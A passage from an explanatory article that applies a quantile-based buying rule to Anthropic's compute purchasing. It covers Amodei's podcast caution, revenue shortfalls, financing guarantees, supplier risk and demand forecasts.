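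The company can order less now if it can buy more later. Suppose v is still 3, but extra capacity is available at short notice for 1.5 per unit. Having too little then costs only 0.5 per missing unit, so the right quantile falls from two-thirds to one-third. The company should order 8 now and buy 12 more if demand reaches 20. Its average profit is 24.8, higher than from ordering 20 at the start, and it makes money even if demand is only 3.

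The weakness of this plan is that spare capacity may be scarce just when the company needs it. Fast growth in AI use would probably raise demand for every developer at once, for the same reason that their trend models are all wrong at the same time.

### Why Anthropic didn't buy on its trend

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the same problem on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, and at the start of 2026 it was running at about $10 billion a year. If that trend continued, the rate would reach $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. Data centres take a year or two to build or reserve, so Anthropic could in theory have ordered $1 trillion a year of compute, starting at the end of 2027.

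Amodei said that even $800 billion of revenue would then bankrupt the company. The gap is a small error by the standards of trend forecasts:

| Growth from $10 billion at the start of 2026 | Revenue rate at the end of 2027 | Shortfall against $1 trillion of compute |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold a year | $1 trillion | None |
| 8.9-fold a year | $800 billion | $200 billion |
| Fivefold a year | $250 billion | $750 billion |
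| Tenfold a year, but one year late | $100 billion | $900 billion |

Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The smallest of these shortfalls would have used up all of it within a year, even before salaries, and Amodei was talking about a five-year commitment.

He therefore planned for revenue in the hundreds of billions rather than the trillions, accepting that Anthropic might not be able to serve all its customers. He thought the company had bought enough compute for quite strong growth, but not enough to keep growing tenfold every year. He also criticised unnamed rivals for buying compute without working out the risks.

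Amodei's example of the industry's finances fits the buying rule closely. A company spends $100 billion on compute, uses half for research and earns $150 billion by serving customers with the other half. He stressed that these numbers were only illustrative. They make v = 1.5 when c = 1, so the company should buy up to the one-third quantile of demand and expect to run short of compute in about two years out of three.

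Anthropic did run short of compute. Deccan Herald's *Anthropic's CEO says it could grow by 80 times this year* reports that the company had planned for about tenfold growth in 2026 but by May was on pace for 80-fold. Growth then slowed, but revenue stayed above the old trend of tenfold annual growth. Starting from $10 billion, that trend gives about $38 billion by the end of July, while the forecasting company FutureSearch cites an actual rate of $65 billion.

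One year of shortage doesn't show that Amodei bought too little, because a sensible buyer with those costs would often run short. The results so far also don't show that he was right about 2027.

The shortage was expensive, however. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that short-term compute, which costs more than Anthropic's long-term contracts, cost the company $5.0 billion in one quarter. Much of this supply comes from SpaceX, under agreements that either side can end with 90 days' notice. SpaceX could give notice from January 2027, before much of the longer-term capacity arrives. So although buying extra compute late worked for Anthropic in 2026, the company can't rely on the same supply for long.

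### The case for building more

Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast's host, argued that Amodei's caution didn't fit his expectation that AI systems would equal a "country of geniuses" within a year or two. Patel said he would happily buy $5 trillion of compute to run such a country. If existing companies were slow to use the systems, he said, the systems could start their own companies or do AI research. He also thought a company buying $300 billion of compute a year would suffer if a competitor bought $1 trillion.

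Amodei answered that the world couldn't produce that much compute by 2027, and that being a year early would still be fatal. He also said the industry was already building at roughly the rate Patel wanted. By his estimate, it was adding 10 to 15 gigawatts of capacity in 2026 and tripling that every year, which would bring spending to several trillion dollars a year by 2028 or 2029.

Patel's point about competition can change how much to buy. The buying rule includes only the profit from the current sale, but a customer who can't get service may leave for good. If each unit of unmet demand also costs k in future profit, the right quantile becomes (v + k − c)/(v + k). In the example with v = 1.5, a k of about 0.2 is enough to raise the best purchase from 8 to 20. That is less than half the profit of 0.5 on each unit sold, so even a modest risk of losing customers could justify buying much more.

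There is some evidence that shortages annoy Anthropic's customers. The industry analyst Nick Patience cites a November survey in which 62% of companies using Claude reported that usage limits or a lack of capacity had slowed or blocked work in the previous 30 days. The figures for ChatGPT and Gemini were 37% and 32%. The survey doesn't show how many customers left, which a planner would need to know to estimate k.

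According to Amodei, a company with less demand than expected uses its spare compute for research. In the example, if an idle unit is worth at least 0.28 to researchers, the company should buy 20 even at v = 1.5. Amodei argued that research has diminishing returns once a company spends tens of billions of dollars a year on it. Patel disagreed, expecting AI that does AI research to make extra compute much more valuable.

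Other companies were already building on a much larger scale. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei suggests OpenAI doesn't "really understand the risks they're taking"* compares Anthropic's reported plans for at least 10 gigawatts with the more than 30 gigawatts in partnerships that OpenAI announced in 2025, though many details of those deals were unclear. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*, lists planned capital spending for 2026 of $200 billion at Amazon, up to $185 billion at Alphabet and up to $135 billion at Meta. Those three have large profits from other businesses and can survive losses that would ruin a company that sells only AI, so they could be right to buy more even if they shared Amodei's forecast exactly.

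By October, Anthropic itself was arguing for more capacity. Its IPO prospectus names compute, not demand, as the limit on its growth, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei's Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026). Totals for its commitments vary, partly because some leave out leased chips. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* puts them at $900.9 billion, mostly for compute, with about half due through 2030. That half works out to a little over $100 billion a year, about a tenth of what the tenfold trend would have justified for 2027 alone. So although Anthropic was buying far more than before, it still wasn't planning for its own growth to continue at the same rate.

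Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute had also risen, from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. With v = 2.08 and c = 1, the right quantile is 52%, well above the one-third in Amodei's example. Anthropic could therefore sensibly have ordered more compute in the autumn than in February, even if its demand forecast hadn't changed.

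This calculation is rough. The next unit of compute may not earn the $2.08 average, especially if Anthropic had to cut prices to sell it, and part of the revenue goes to sales partners. The buying rule also covers only one period. In early 2025, at $0.40 per dollar, following it would have meant buying nothing, even though Anthropic was then paying for research and growth that produced the later revenue.

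### Who pays for idle compute

The buying rule assumes the buyer bears the whole loss on idle capacity. Financing contracts can move some of that loss to lenders, suppliers and customers.

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a deal for more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips. Investors committed to lend $34.5 billion to a company created for the deal, which buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments repay the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, the chip designer Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the chips. Broadcom then covers most of any remaining shortfall on $30 billion of the debt.

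The other $4.5 billion has no such guarantee, and its investors are repaid last. They receive 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on the largest guaranteed part, which is $24 billion. The difference also reflects the order of repayment, so Broadcom's guarantee is worth at most $660 million a year on that part.

A similar arrangement pays for the buildings. Five project companies borrowed about $15.2 billion for data centres that the firm Fluidstack will rent and supply to Anthropic. Google will cover part of the loss if Fluidstack defaults. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth, because lenders provided almost $50 billion for a plan that Anthropic announced when its revenue was below $9 billion a year.

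These contracts change who bears the loss if Anthropic can't pay. While it can pay, they don't make idle chips cheaper for it, because it owes the rent whether or not it uses them. Changing who bears the loss can affect how much a company wants to buy. In the example with v = 1.5, suppose the company can lose at most 5 before lenders and guarantors bear the rest. Buying 20 then earns the company 3.85 on average, more than the 3.10 from buying 8. Lenders and guarantors lose 2.13 on average, so the total for everyone involved is still only 1.72.

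If the lenders charge the company for that expected loss, buying 8 becomes the better choice again. They therefore need a good demand forecast as much as the buyer does. Weak demand for AI would also lower the resale value of the chips, so the lenders' collateral would be worth least when they most need it. And a guarantor like Broadcom, which profits from each additional chip, has a reason to accept more risk than an independent lender would.

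Contracts that let the buyer cancel would reduce the loss directly, but most of Anthropic's don't. Observer reports that the company owes about 80% of one large set of commitments regardless of use. In the example, avoiding a fifth of the bill for idle units would not change the best purchase at v = 1.5. The company would have to avoid 28% of that bill for buying 20 to be worthwhile, the same threshold as for the research value of idle compute.

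Many of Anthropic's own customers, by contrast, can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. In June, customers had contracted for only about $10.8 billion of future services, while Anthropic's cloud commitments come to at least $475 billion. Anthropic is trying to shift some of this risk to customers by offering discounts for multi-year contracts with minimum payments.

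Suppliers may also fail to deliver. Cape Fear Advisors count $213.8 billion in arrangements that depend on a supplier's financing, facilities or approvals, or that include a right to terminate. Patience gives two examples: Anthropic may cancel a $34.9 billion contract with Lambda, which missed a deadline, and up to $44.6 billion of capacity from Nscale depends on financing that Nscale hasn't found. A planner therefore needs to forecast how much of an order will arrive, as well as demand.

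### Capability, demand and revenue

Deciding how much compute capacity to add takes more than a forecast of AI capability. In February, Amodei thought trillions of dollars in revenue might come one, two or even five years after the "country of geniuses", though he doubted it would take as long as five. Even a perfect forecast of when the capability arrives would leave most of the uncertainty about that delay.

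In his medical example, an AI system might discover a cure quickly, but companies would still have to test it, get approval and manufacture it. Ordinary businesses can also be slow to adopt AI. Observer's contributor, who works with large companies, finds that many have only a handful of AI agents and use AI for basic tasks that older models could already do. That is one person's experience, but slow adoption is a plausible reason why spending might lag behind benchmark scores.

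Better AI can reduce demand for a company's products if a rival builds it. Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth slowed from more than 100% in the second quarter of 2026 to about 45% in the third. thezvi attributes much of the slowdown to competition from OpenAI, whose GPT-6 Astra impressed users while some of Anthropic's models disappointed them. Someone who correctly forecast rapid progress in frontier AI could still have overestimated Anthropic's sales.

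When customers want more compute than a company has, supply also limits its revenue. A curve fitted to that revenue underestimates demand, and the company may order too little again. Anthropic could learn more about demand from records of refused requests and usage limits than from sales alone.

FutureSearch publishes a forecast in a form capacity planners can use. For Anthropic's annual revenue rate by May 2027, it gives a median of $128 billion, with a 10% chance of less than $92 billion and a 10% chance of more than $188 billion. Anthropic's old tenfold trend would pass $200 billion by then, which is above that range.

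If the logarithm of revenue is roughly normal on each side of the median, the one-third quantile is about $115 billion and the two-thirds quantile about $146 billion. If revenue were a fair measure of demand, a company with v = 1.5 would prepare for the lower level and a company with v = 3 for the higher. A planner given only the median would have to guess how far above or below it to plan.

Even this forecast can't simply replace a forecast of demand, because it depends on how much capacity Anthropic will have. FutureSearch raised its median from $115 billion after the prospectus came out, and lists new capacity among the reasons to expect more revenue. If Anthropic used this forecast to decide how much capacity to buy, it would be relying on a number that already assumes how much it will buy. It would do better to ask for several forecasts of demand at stated prices, each assuming unlimited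 capacity, and then apply its own costs and limit on losses.
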